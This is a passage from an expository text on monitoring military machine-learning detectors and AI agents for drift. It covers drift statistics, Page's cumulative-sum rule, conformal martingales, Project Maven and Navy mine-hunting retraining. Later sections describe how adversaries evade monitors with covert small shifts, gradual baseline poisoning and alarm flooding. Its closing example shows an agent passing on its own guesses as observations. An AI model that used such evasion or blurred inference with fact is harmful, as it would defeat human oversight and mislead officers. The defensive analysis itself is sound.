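A change in class frequencies means that *P*ₒₗ𝒹(*y*) ≠ *P*ₙₑ𝓌(*y*). *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, calls this label drift or prior probability shift. Suppose 20% of enemy vehicles are tanks in September and 50% are tanks in October, because an armoured brigade has arrived. Each tank looks as it did before. But if a shape under a tarpaulin is equally common among tanks and other vehicles, the chance that it is a tank has risen from 20% to 50%, and a detector trained on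 the September mix will underestimate that chance.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between the input *x* and the correct answer *y*, so that *P*ₒₗ𝒹(*y*|*x*) ≠ *P*ₙₑ𝓌(*y*|*x*). The enemy might fit tanks with the frames and green covers of local farm lorries, so that a picture that used to mean "lorry" now often means "tank". Deliberate camouflage like this counts as drift because the statistical definition covers any change in *P*(*x*, *y*), whatever its cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, describes concept drift as hard to detect because the variable that changes is hidden. The monitor has the pictures and the detector's answers, but not the correct answers.

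The classification of drift also depends on what the monitor records. New paint changes some pixels, so a monitor that compares whole pictures may register a change in inputs. If the monitor records only whether each picture shows day or night, it registers no change in inputs, and the paint's whole effect is classified as a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.

### Comparing two windows of data

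Most drift monitors compare a reference window, such as a week of pictures from June, with a recent one. The population stability index (PSI) does this for data in categories. If *pⱼ* is the share of category *j* in the reference window and *qⱼ* its share in the recent window, then

PSI = Σ (*qⱼ* − *pⱼ*) ln(*qⱼ*/*pⱼ*).

In June, 20% of the pictures from the forty vehicles are taken at night. By December, with longer nights and the same patrol hours, 40% are. The night category contributes 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.139, and the day category contributes −0.2 × ln 0.75, or 0.058. The index is about 0.196.

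Qlik's *Monitoring data drift in deployed models*, the documentation of a commercial tool, classes index values between 0.1 and 0.25 as minor drift and advises users to consider retraining from 0.25. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that these bands have no statistical basis, because chance variation in the index depends on the number of categories and the sample sizes. Building on earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, Ba multiplies the index by *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* and *m* are the numbers of pictures in the two windows. Without drift, the result follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of categories.

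For two categories, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty. With 100 pictures in each window, an index of 0.196 gives 9.8, which is strong evidence of a change. With 30 pictures in each, it gives 2.9, which could easily be chance. With a million in each, even a rise from 20% to 20.2% would be significant, though it would hardly matter to the officer. The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent, but pictures taken a second apart are nearly identical, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of pictures.

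The index also depends on where engineers draw the boundaries between categories, and with a single category it is always zero. It is undefined if a category is empty in one window, which would happen with the first snowfall if "snow" were a category. Ba notes that some practitioners set the undefined term to zero, but in this case they would discard the change that matters. Ba instead recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which remains finite when a category is empty.

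The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one measured quantity, such as brightness, across two windows without sorting it into categories. For every value *t*, it finds the share of pictures at or below *t* in each window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 20% of June's pictures and 40% of December's are darker than some level, the gap is at least 0.20. With 1,000 independent pictures in each window, chance produces a gap above 0.061 about one time in twenty, so the test would easily detect the darkening caused by longer nights.

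The test is weak for rare objects. If bridge-laying vehicles go from one picture in 2,000 to one in 1,000, and nothing else changes, the gap for any measured quantity can grow by at most 0.0005. The test would need about 15 million independent pictures in each window to detect a gap that small. It also examines one quantity at a time, so it can miss changes in how quantities occur together. If enemy vehicles used to drive on roads by day and through woods by night, and now do the reverse, the share of dark pictures and the share of woodland pictures may both stay the same.

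Maximum mean discrepancy, the similarity calculation that *Model Equality Testing* used to compare language models' answers, can detect this kind of changed combination. For pictures, engineers first use a neural network to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content. DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data* shows how to run several drift detectors on such embeddings. Comparing two windows of 1,000 pictures takes about two million similarity calculations, which is easy for a server but a burden for a vehicle's computer.

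The result depends on what the embedding preserves. A distant truck may fill only 800 pixels of a two-megapixel picture (0.04%), and the embedding may be almost the same whether the truck has old or new paint. An alert also does not identify which pictures caused it. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) reports that the usual way of finding them, running statistical tests on small regions of the data, tends to fail on image streams.

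### Longer nights, then new paint

Suppose the detector gives the correct answer for 90% of day pictures and 60% of night pictures. In June, 80% of the pictures are taken by day, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%, or 84%. In December, 60% are taken by day, so its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%. In January, the enemy repaints its vehicles, and accuracy falls to 70% by day and 50% by night.

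| Month | Night pictures | Accuracy by day | Accuracy by night | Overall accuracy | PSI against previous period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 20% | 90% | 60% | 84% | – |
| December | 40% | 90% | 60% | 78% | 0.196 |
| January | 40% | 70% | 50% | 62% | 0 |

The longer nights lowered accuracy by six percentage points and produced an index of 0.196. The paint lowered accuracy by 16 points but did not change the index. The index can also rise when accuracy barely changes. If the detector had been 88% accurate at night, December's index would still have been 0.196, but overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.4 points. Leest and colleagues likewise conclude from practitioners' reports that some shifts are harmless and that some failures produce no detectable shift.

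They illustrate the difficulty with a website whose logs suddenly contain fewer visits from young users. An advertising campaign for older customers may have changed the mix temporarily, in which case engineers should wait. If a competitor has changed young users' behaviour, they should retrain the model, and if a software fault has corrupted the data, they should repair the software. The drift alert is the same in all three cases. In the valley, staff would need weather reports, patrol schedules and maintenance logs to tell snow from a dirty lens. To learn that the vehicles had new paint, they would need a report from someone who had seen them.

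Overall accuracy can also hide the failure that matters most. If the detector went from finding 90% of bridge-laying vehicles to finding none, its accuracy over all pictures would fall by less than 0.05 points.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

If *f*(*x*) is the detector's answer for picture *x*, its accuracy is

Σ *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* = *f*(*x*)|*x*),

summed over all possible pictures. Pictures without labels (correct answers supplied by someone who knows them) provide evidence about *P*(*x*), and running the detector gives *f*(*x*). Neither provides the last term. A perfectly hidden tank and an ordinary hedge produce the same pixels and the same answer, so two valleys with very different numbers of hidden tanks can supply identical data. No calculation on that data can give the right accuracy for both.

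The same problem arises with imperfect camouflage if the monitor keeps only the detector's answers. Suppose that in trials the detector answered "tank" for 80% of tanks and 5% of trucks, and that it now answers "tank" for 42.5% of vehicles. If its error rates are unchanged, half the vehicles are tanks and its accuracy is 87.5%. But it would also answer "tank" for 42.5% of vehicles if mud made it mistake 20% of trucks for tanks and only 37.5% of the vehicles were tanks. Its accuracy would then be 80%.

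Every estimate of accuracy made without labels therefore depends on something having stayed fixed. The 78% estimate for December is valid only if accuracy within the day and night groups is the same as in June, which was true until the enemy repainted its vehicles. The 87.5% estimate for the tanks is valid only if the error rates for each class are the same as in trials.

Other methods use the detector's confidence scores. Average threshold confidence (ATC) works in three steps.

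1. Engineers run the detector on labelled test pictures and measure its accuracy, here 84%.
2. They choose a threshold that exactly 84% of the scores exceed, say 0.62.
3. In service, they count the scores above 0.62 and take that share as the estimated accuracy.

If 78% of December's scores exceed 0.62, the estimate is 78%, which is correct. The method works only if the detector's confidence scores fall as its accuracy falls. After the repainting, it might report "empty road" as confidently as before, and ATC would still give 78% when the true figure was 62%. Staff most need an estimate when the inputs differ substantially from those used to calibrate the confidence scores, but *Trimming the Risk* (2024), on industrial inspection systems, predicts that the scores will become less reliable in those conditions.

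A simpler signal is the entropy of each answer, −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*, where *pₖ* is the probability that the detector assigns to class *k*. With two classes, an even split gives 0.69 and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06. A rise in average entropy means the detector's predictions are less certain. DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* applies this measure to a detector for everyday objects and drone pictures taken over open water. The contrast is much larger than between September and October in one valley, so the test is easy.

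Tests against known answers are more informative. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) tested a drift-score threshold that it had set in advance. The threshold caused no false alarms under three definitions of when the drift began. While the score stayed below the threshold, the model's normalised AUC remained within three standard deviations of its average in the reference period. But the paper established this link between score and accuracy on medical images, and the link might not hold against an enemy who designs camouflage to deceive the detector.

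Hansen, Echeverria and colleagues (2025), in *Using Drift Planning to Improve Safety of Visual Navigation*, tested an ATC-based measure on a task closer to military use. The team, mainly from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, built Portend, a toolset for preparing drift monitors before a system goes into service. It adds artificial drift to test data, computes how the chosen measure and the model's performance respond, and helps developers set an alert level that suits the system's needs. For the valley, developers could darken labelled summer pictures or add fog in small steps until accuracy fell below 75%, then note the ATC value.

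Hansen and colleagues tested Portend on a simulated drone that finds its position by using a neural network to compare camera images with stored ones. They report that the monitor could detect when drift had pushed the model's performance below a threshold. The simulator supplies the drone's true position, which is seldom available on a battlefield, so they could check the monitor directly. The method can prepare a monitor only for the kinds of drift that developers think to simulate, which are more likely to include darkness and fog than the enemy's next paint scheme. Ba's 2026 simulations do not fill this gap because they test only how well the statistics detect changed category frequencies.

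### Late and selective ground truth

None of these assumptions would be necessary with enough labels. Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* describes the standard procedure of measuring accuracy continuously and retraining when it falls below a set level, but adds that the necessary labels are often too expensive or impossible to get in time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies and articles, found that monitors commonly use drift as a substitute for accuracy for this reason.

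War makes labels scarce, especially for targets the detector misses, because staff usually investigate what it reports, by sending a drone or examining the site of a strike. If 95 of 100 reported trucks turn out to be trucks, staff know that few reports are false, but not how many trucks the detector missed, because nobody checked the roads it reported as empty. A detector that had begun to miss half of all trucks could still be right in 95 of 100 reports.

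A random sample of all pictures would avoid this bias, and it could be small. If the detector's accuracy had been 78%, the accuracy measured on 100 independent pictures would vary by chance by about four points either way, so a fall to 62% would be obvious. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each picture could finish in under an hour. But the analyst may also mistake a well-covered tank for a lorry, and the label would then have the same error as the detector's answer.

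A force can label some images without relying on anyone to recognise what they show, because it knows where its own vehicles are. It can then check whether the detector finds those vehicles in fog or snow. It could also paint one of them in the enemy's new colours and drive it past the cameras to measure how the paint affects detection, but only after somebody had noticed that the enemy's colours had changed.

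Delayed inspections are a further problem because they can make accuracy figures out of date. If staff can inspect a road only after the front has moved, perhaps three weeks later, and the enemy repaints every two weeks, each accuracy figure is based on paint the enemy has already replaced. An enemy can also introduce changes slowly enough that they look seasonal.

### Maven's detectors in unfamiliar places

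The accuracy figures for Project Maven come mostly from its earlier detectors and are based on different measures. In its first combat trials, in the Middle East in December 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Lawfare, drawing on journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, reports that special forces who used the software early on in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

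Both figures could be true of the same detector. If a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 bushes as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections are false. An "accuracy" figure therefore cannot serve as a baseline unless accuracy is defined.

In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. Only two dozen of the more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 remained for use there. The correct label for a tank without a turret depends on whether the user wants to count tanks or find ones that can still fight.

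In 2024 an officer of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Manson that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. If a third of the pictures showed snow and Maven's accuracy on the rest was 60%, its overall accuracy would be at most 50%.

These numbers are weak evidence of how Maven's detectors perform in late 2026, because developers have had years to retrain them. However, Maven's exposure to unfamiliar conditions has grown. The Wire China, in its introduction to an interview with Manson, describes Maven as integrated into all US military commands and deployed around the world.

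### Retraining in days

The US Navy has faced the same problem under water. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, states that existing target recognition software suits uniform seabeds with little marine life. In coastal waters, clutter from marine life makes it harder for the software to pick out targets. Sandy, rocky and debris-covered seabeds also look different on sonar.

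Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) began in 2022 with the aim of retraining and updating the models on mine-hunting underwater drones more quickly. The Navy runs it with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology. In 2024 Bloomberg quoted a DIU officer as saying that deploying a new model had taken six months and now took less than a week. When a drone surfaces, the Navy sends it the new model remotely instead of lifting the drone out of the water.

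Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a 97% reduction in update time, from six months to a few days, and says this was demonstrated at an exercise in autumn 2023. Verdict gives the same two times but attributes them to a DIU blog post, so its agreement with Defense Daily is weak confirmation. Domino Data Lab, the project's main software contractor, claims a larger gain, saying that retraining fell from 12 months to six days and deployment from six months to six days. These figures measure speed, not how much accuracy the faster updates restored in unfamiliar waters.

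The Navy has kept paying for the work. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported an award to continue it, and in 2026 the Navy signed another deal with Domino, worth $99.7 million. According to Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, the new software is meant for the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran has mined. It will use sonar and cameras to monitor detection models in the field so that operators can find failures and send corrections within days.

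Mine-hunting is a favourable case because labels are comparatively easy to obtain. Sailors already review the drones' images. A mine on the seabed also usually stays where it is, so another drone can return for a closer look, whereas trucks in the valley drive away. Training one Maven algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At 30 seconds each, labelling them would take 83 hours, and the images would also have to show the new paint.

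If staff needed three weeks to notice the paint and two more to collect and label enough pictures, cutting the remaining work from 180 days to six would reduce the total delay from 215 days to 41. Of those 41 days, 35 would pass before retraining began. The new model would also need its own hash, canary answers and reference window.

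## Deciding when a change is an alarm

Staff might take three weeks to notice that the enemy has repainted its vehicles, and part of that delay depends on the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold shortens the detection delay (the time or number of observations between a change and the alert) but produces more false alarms. Engineers cannot set the threshold as they would for a single test, because the monitor repeats its test for as long as the system is in service.

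Suppose a daily test on vehicle 17 has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% within 100 days and 97% within a year. A more useful measure is the average time to a false alarm, the mean number of observations before the monitor raises an alert when nothing has changed. For this test, it is 100 days. An average of 10,000 observations would mean a false alarm about every three hours if the monitor takes one observation a second, every week at one a minute, and every 27 years at one a day.

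### The cumulative-sum rule

Testing each observation separately also wastes evidence. If a vehicle's readings have been slightly high for 20 minutes, no single reading may look unusual, but the run of them does. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule that adds up such small departures. Let *xₜ* be the reading at time *t*, measured in standard deviations from its baseline average. The monitor starts with *S₀* = 0 and calculates

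*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *xₜ* − *k*),

and it raises an alarm when *Sₜ* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is the amount by which a reading must exceed the average before it counts as evidence of a change.

With *k* = 0.5, the readings 0.3, 1.4, 0.9, −0.6 and 2.1 give sums of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.2 and 1.8. While the readings average 0, the sum tends to fall back to zero. If their average rises to 1, the sum grows by about 0.5 per reading and crosses a threshold of 7.35 after about 15 readings. A second sum, with the signs of the readings reversed, detects a fall in the average.

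Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain where the rule comes from. For each reading, the monitor takes the logarithm of how much more probable that reading would be after the change than before it. For every possible starting time, it adds the logarithms from that point on, then keeps the largest total, so it does not need to know when the change began. Resetting a running sum to zero whenever it falls below zero gives the same result without storing old readings. For normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1, the best *k* is half the shift engineers want to detect.

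### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, found how short the delay can be. He considered the worst case over all possible times of the change and all possible readings before it. If *γ* is the average time to a false alarm and *I* is the average information per observation, the smallest achievable delay is roughly

ln *γ* / *I*.

Here *I* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm described above after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition that each observation after the change adds *I* units of evidence on average, and that a monitor with so few false alarms needs ln *γ* units before it raises an alarm.

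For normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1, a shift of *δ* gives *I* = *δ*²/2. With one false alarm per 10,000 observations, ln *γ* is 9.21. A shift of one standard deviation gives *I* = 0.5, so the delay is about 18 observations. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation gives *I* = 0.031, so the delay is about 295 observations.

These delays are somewhat too long, because Lorden's formula becomes exact only as *γ* grows without limit. A more accurate approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives shorter delays, especially for the small shift.

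| Shift, in standard deviations | Lorden's formula | Cumulative sum, finer approximation | Testing each reading separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | about 300 |
| 0.25 | 295 | about 150 | about 3,800 |

All the methods in the table have the same average time to a false alarm. George Moustakides proved in 1986, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount, that Page's rule with the right threshold has the shortest worst-case delay for any *γ*. Improving on the third column therefore requires more informative readings. The hallucination paper, which is about detecting where errors begin in language models' output, estimated that its 33 measurements supplied about 3.5 units per token, seven times as much as a shift of one standard deviation. That estimate depends on a simplified statistical model of the measurements.

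*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that raising the threshold lengthens the time to a false alarm exponentially but the detection delay only linearly. Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds about nine observations to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 150 for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

The results assume that engineers know the size of the shift and that the readings are independent. A rule tuned to a shift of one standard deviation takes about 520 observations to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, more than three times as long as a rule tuned to the smaller shift. Lorden also analysed a version that checks every size above a chosen minimum, and it reaches the same limit when the time between false alarms is long. Dependence between readings is harder to correct for. One passing cloud can produce a long run of high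 readings, which makes false alarms more frequent than calculated.

### Forty vehicles

If each vehicle supplies one reading a minute and raises a false alarm every 10,000 readings on average, the forty vehicles together produce almost six false alarms a day. To reduce this to about one a week, each vehicle's average time to a false alarm must be forty times as long. By Lorden's formula, this adds ln 40 / 0.5, or about seven minutes, to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation.

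Combining the vehicles' readings can shorten the delay if the change affects all of them. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation on forty independent vehicles supplies 1.25 units of information a minute, and the formula gives a delay of seven minutes, compared with 295 for one vehicle. But if only vehicle 17 has shifted, by a full standard deviation, the combined reading moves by just 0.16 standard deviations. A fleet therefore needs a sum for each vehicle as well as one for all of them. The vehicles also share weather, so their readings are not fully independent.

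Even a low false-alarm rate can leave real alarms in the minority. Suppose every vehicle undergoes three daily tests, one each for confidence scores, picture brightness and radio traffic, and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate. Across the fleet's 40 vehicles, the tests will raise an average of 1.2 false alarms a day (40 × 3 × 0.01). Suppose also that an intruder has compromised the vehicle on one in every 1,000 vehicle-days, and that each test detects 95% of these cases. Over 25 days, or 1,000 vehicle-days, each test will raise an average of 0.95 real alarms and 10 false ones, so only about 8.7% of its alarms will be real.

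The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common compromises are, which staff in the valley would not know. If the rate were one in 100, about half the alarms would be real. If it were one in 100,000, about one alarm in a thousand would be. At the original rate, a test that caught every compromise would raise the share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

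They could do this by requiring two of the three tests to agree. If the tests err independently, false alarms fall to 0.03% of vehicle-days, detection rises to 99%, and 77% of alarms are real. These figures would not hold in a snowstorm that changes the brightness and the confidence scores at once, because the errors would no longer be independent.

Leest and colleagues, drawing on interviews and case studies, identify alert fatigue as one of three main problems in monitoring models, partly because tests that compare two windows of data raise too many alerts. Engineers often set thresholds by personal judgement, for example by alerting when a customer group changes by more than ten percent, and record the reasons only in chat messages. Their successors then cannot tell whether a threshold had any basis.

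### Tests that stay valid at any time

Page's rule limits how often false alarms occur on average, but it will eventually raise one if it runs long enough. Some newer tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often staff check the result.

These tests treat evidence as winnings from a bet. The monitor ranks each new score against a set of baseline scores and computes a conformal p-value, *p*, the share of scores at least as high as the new one. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each observation by

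1 + *ε*(*p* − 0.5),

where the gambler chooses *ε* between −1 and 1 before seeing *p*. The multiplier averages 1 when nothing has changed, so the gambler cannot expect a profit. The gambler's wealth is a conformal martingale, and it grows quickly only if the scores no longer resemble the baseline. More generally, an e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value never exceeds 1 at any stopping time while nothing has changed. A stopping time is any rule for deciding when to stop that uses only the data so far.

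The probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. If every *p* after a change were 0.1 and the gambler chose *ε* = −1, the wealth would grow by a factor of 1.4 with each observation and pass 100 after 14. Engineers can keep the chance of any false alarm across forty vehicles to at most 1% by raising each threshold to 4,000. Detection in the example would then take 25 observations instead of 14, and the 1% limit holds even if the vehicles' readings are related.

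*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared martingales with an earlier method that tracks a model's errors directly. On three sets of tabular data, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, the martingales detected a harmful change after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations. The earlier method needed 537, 603 and 803. A version of the martingale method that controlled only the average time to a false alarm, set at 20,000 observations, needed 102, 156 and 143. At these settings, the stronger guarantee therefore increased the delay by 13% to 22%.

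*WATCH* is also designed to avoid alarms about harmless changes. When the inputs begin to shift, it gives more weight to the baseline examples that resemble the new inputs. In a test with photographs, slightly brightening fewer than half of them set off an ordinary martingale, but the weighted version raised an alarm only when the change was severe. A second martingale uses only the inputs. If the main one raises an alarm and the second does not, the cause is probably concept drift, such as new camouflage. However, the main martingale needs the correct answers, which staff in the valley seldom have. Prinster and colleagues also later added a missing assumption to one of their theorems, though they say their experiments and practical claims are unaffected.

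Martingales can respond slowly to a change that comes late. A gambler who keeps *ε* at −1 while nothing changes loses about 4.5% of the remaining wealth per observation. After 1,000 observations without a change, the gambler would need about 148 more, instead of 14, to recover the loss and reach a wealth of 100. The standard method also adds each new score to the set used for ranking, so after a change the set gradually fills with changed scores, which then look normal.

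Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, address both problems. They keep the baseline fixed and divide the initial money among many gamblers who start at different times, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period, and they prove that no method with this kind of false-alarm guarantee can avoid this growth. In their experiments with simulated data and corrupted photographs, the method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier martingales after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations. The software described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) already includes a related technique, a restarting test for late changes.

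A fixed baseline has sampling error, so the new method subtracts an allowance for it from every bet. With 1,000 baseline scores and 99% confidence, the simplest allowance is 0.05. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation moves the average *p* by only 0.03, less than the allowance, so the method cannot reliably detect it however long the monitor runs. Detecting it reliably would take a baseline of more than 3,300 scores.

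The guarantee covers only alarms that occur by chance while the data stay the same. When winter arrives in the valley, the data change, so an alarm is correct by the test's standard even if no one has tampered with the vehicles.

### Changes that are too small or too slow

An adversary who knows the monitor's settings can choose a change small enough to stay hidden. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an attacker who knows the required average time to a false alarm, *γ*, and makes the change smaller as *γ* increases. The delay of Page's rule can then grow in proportion to *γ* instead of its logarithm. For example, with an average of one false alarm per 10,000 observations, a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation takes about 5,600 observations to detect, by which time a false alarm is already likely.

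Such an attacker usually does less damage. The vehicles in the valley measure distance with a standard error of 0.2 kilometres, so a shift of a hundredth of that misplaces a truck by two metres, which hardly matters. Ramtin and colleagues therefore measure total damage by combining the delay with the size of the statistical change. But a small statistical change can still do great damage if, for example, it hides only the rare bridge-laying vehicles.

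The pattern of a change over time also affects whether it is detected. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can drift in ways that common drift detectors miss. For example, if a monitored system's behaviour alternates daily between normal and altered, a comparison of this fortnight with the last will find the same mixture in both.

The baseline itself poses a more serious difficulty. A baseline fixed in June will raise alarms every winter, so engineers often let it adapt by replacing old readings with new ones. An intruder can then move it by changing the readings gradually. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) is the classic study of this problem, in monitors for internet traffic. The group's earlier summary, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008),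 reports that a monitor trained on clean data missed 4% of attacks, but missed 50% after an intruder had slowly increased the amount of misleading traffic over three weeks. As a defence, *Antidote* proposes learning normal traffic with a method less sensitive to extreme values.

An intruder can move a baseline faster if it drops old readings sooner. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a simple monitor that accepts any reading within a distance *r* of the average of past readings. Suppose the average covers one week of readings, 10,080 at one a minute, and the intruder controls all of them. By always sending readings at the edge of the accepted range, he can move the average by *r*/10,080 each minute, or *r* a week. If the monitor instead averages every reading since it started, each new one counts for less. After a clean first week,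 moving the average by 3*r* takes about 19 weeks instead of three, and moving it by 10*r* takes more than 400 years. However, this baseline also adapts just as slowly to legitimate changes, such as the arrival of winter.

Kloft and Laskov also prove a strict limit on how far the intruder can move the average if he controls only a fixed share of the data, because the honest readings keep pulling it back. In the simplest version, with a share *v*, the average settles at *rv*/(1 − *v*). If the baseline is built from all forty vehicles and one is compromised, *v* is 2.5%, and the intruder can move the average by less than 3% of *r*. A separate baseline for vehicle 17 would have no such limit. However, a shared baseline needs a larger *r* to tolerate differences between vehicles, and it offers no protection if a malicious update reaches all forty. The proof also assumes that the monitor accepts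 every honest reading.

Later evidence suggests that some monitors are harder to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested neural networks that learn the normal behaviour of industrial equipment and keep retraining to follow drift. The attacker controlled a sensor and knew the detector's weights and training schedule, yet these detectors were more robust than those studied in other fields. This is encouraging for physical systems, where a false reading has to agree with many others, but it does not show that a monitor of a language model's summaries would be as robust.

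Retraining the decision model creates the same risk. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, warns that when correct answers arrive late, poisoned data can enter a retraining batch before anyone discovers it. A force that retrains its detectors within days to keep up with new paint has less time to check the new pictures.

Engineers can combine an adaptive baseline with a fixed one. The adaptive baseline, such as last week's readings, reveals sudden changes. The fixed baseline changes only when officials sign a new one, so it shows the total change since the last signing. If the adaptive baseline moves more than, say, half a standard deviation from the fixed one, a person has to approve any further movement. Officials can sign a separate baseline for each season to avoid alarms about normal seasonal changes, but this takes a year of data that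 they have reason to trust, because an intruder may have changed the readings slowly enough to look seasonal.

### How people respond to alarms

The calculations so far assume that someone investigates every alarm. In 1995 the psychologist James Bliss and two colleagues interrupted students with alarms during a demanding task, after telling them that 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms would be true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If staff in the valley did the same with a test whose alarms are real 8.7% of the time, they would investigate about one alarm in eleven. The test detects 95% of compromised vehicles, but the staff would investigate only about 8% of them. The 8.7% rate is far below the lowest rate in the experiment, and trained staff may respond differently from students. But it is plausible that staff would investigate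 fewer alarms when fewer are real, since each investigation takes time from other work.

An enemy can exploit this response. Kloft and Laskov describe attackers who send large amounts of junk data to cause so many false alarms that the operator switches the monitor off. In the valley, a few days of harmless interference with the radio links might make the staff ignore a real alarm.

Automation that is usually right causes the opposite problem. People accept its output without checking it adequately, which is called automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task with accurate instruments. Some students also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the instruments. When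 the aid recommended a wrong action, about two-thirds followed it, although the instruments contradicted it.

A 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh suggests that people watch an automatic system less closely when its reliability is constant. Participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. Participants who had only the engines to watch noticed nearly all the failures, so workload was a large part of the cause. The simulations were simple and little was at stake, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an officer would miss an error.

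Richard and colleagues warn that the presence of an operator does not guarantee human oversight. They treat operators' reliance on a system as part of its performance, and say that people can adjust their reliance properly only if they know how well the system performs. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day learns little about their accuracy if nobody reports back on the wrong ones. Supervisors could insert a few recommendations with known errors into exercises and record how many the officer rejects. They could test the response to alarms in the same way, although every planted alarm adds to the number that staff have to investigate.

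## Agents whose behaviour changes without a new version

An AI agent that keeps notes can behave differently next week even if nobody has changed its model or software. Suppose the force in the valley replaces its summary-writing model with an agent that can query the vehicles' cameras, read radar tracks, request drone flights and save notes for later shifts. Before the model takes a step, software assembles its input,

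*x* = *S* ‖ *M* ‖ *T* ‖ *q*,

where *S* is the standing instructions, *M* the notes from memory, *T* the descriptions of the tools and *q* the current request. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, use this notation to study how memory affects an agent's actions.

The approving office can hash the model, *S* and *T*, and all three hashes may match for months. *M* changes whenever the agent saves a note, so its hash may change every few minutes, and a mismatch does not show whether something is wrong. Version control records declared changes to the software, which do not include new notes. Yet a note can affect which camera the agent queries next, and therefore what it observes and writes down after that.

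### Inherited notes at a change of watch

Richard and colleagues, whose paper opens with the announcement of Agent Network, illustrate the problem with an imagined group of warships. An agent combines radar, aircraft, sonar and allied reports into one picture and maintains it from one watch to the next. When the watch changes, it passes on observations and its own inferences without marking which is which. The relieving officer gets an up-to-date picture but cannot judge how reliable each part is. Because the software version is the same, nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the system as it was when tested, but would remove the continuity between watches that made it useful.

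In the valley, a camera records three trucks at a mill at 02:00, and the agent notes "three trucks at the mill, probably a fuel depot". At 04:00 it shortens its notes to save space and writes "fuel depot at the mill". The officer who takes over at 06:00 reads this as if someone had seen a depot. The agent also retrieves the note, and interprets the next truck on that road as a fuel delivery. There now seem to be two pieces of evidence for a depot, but the second depends on the first.

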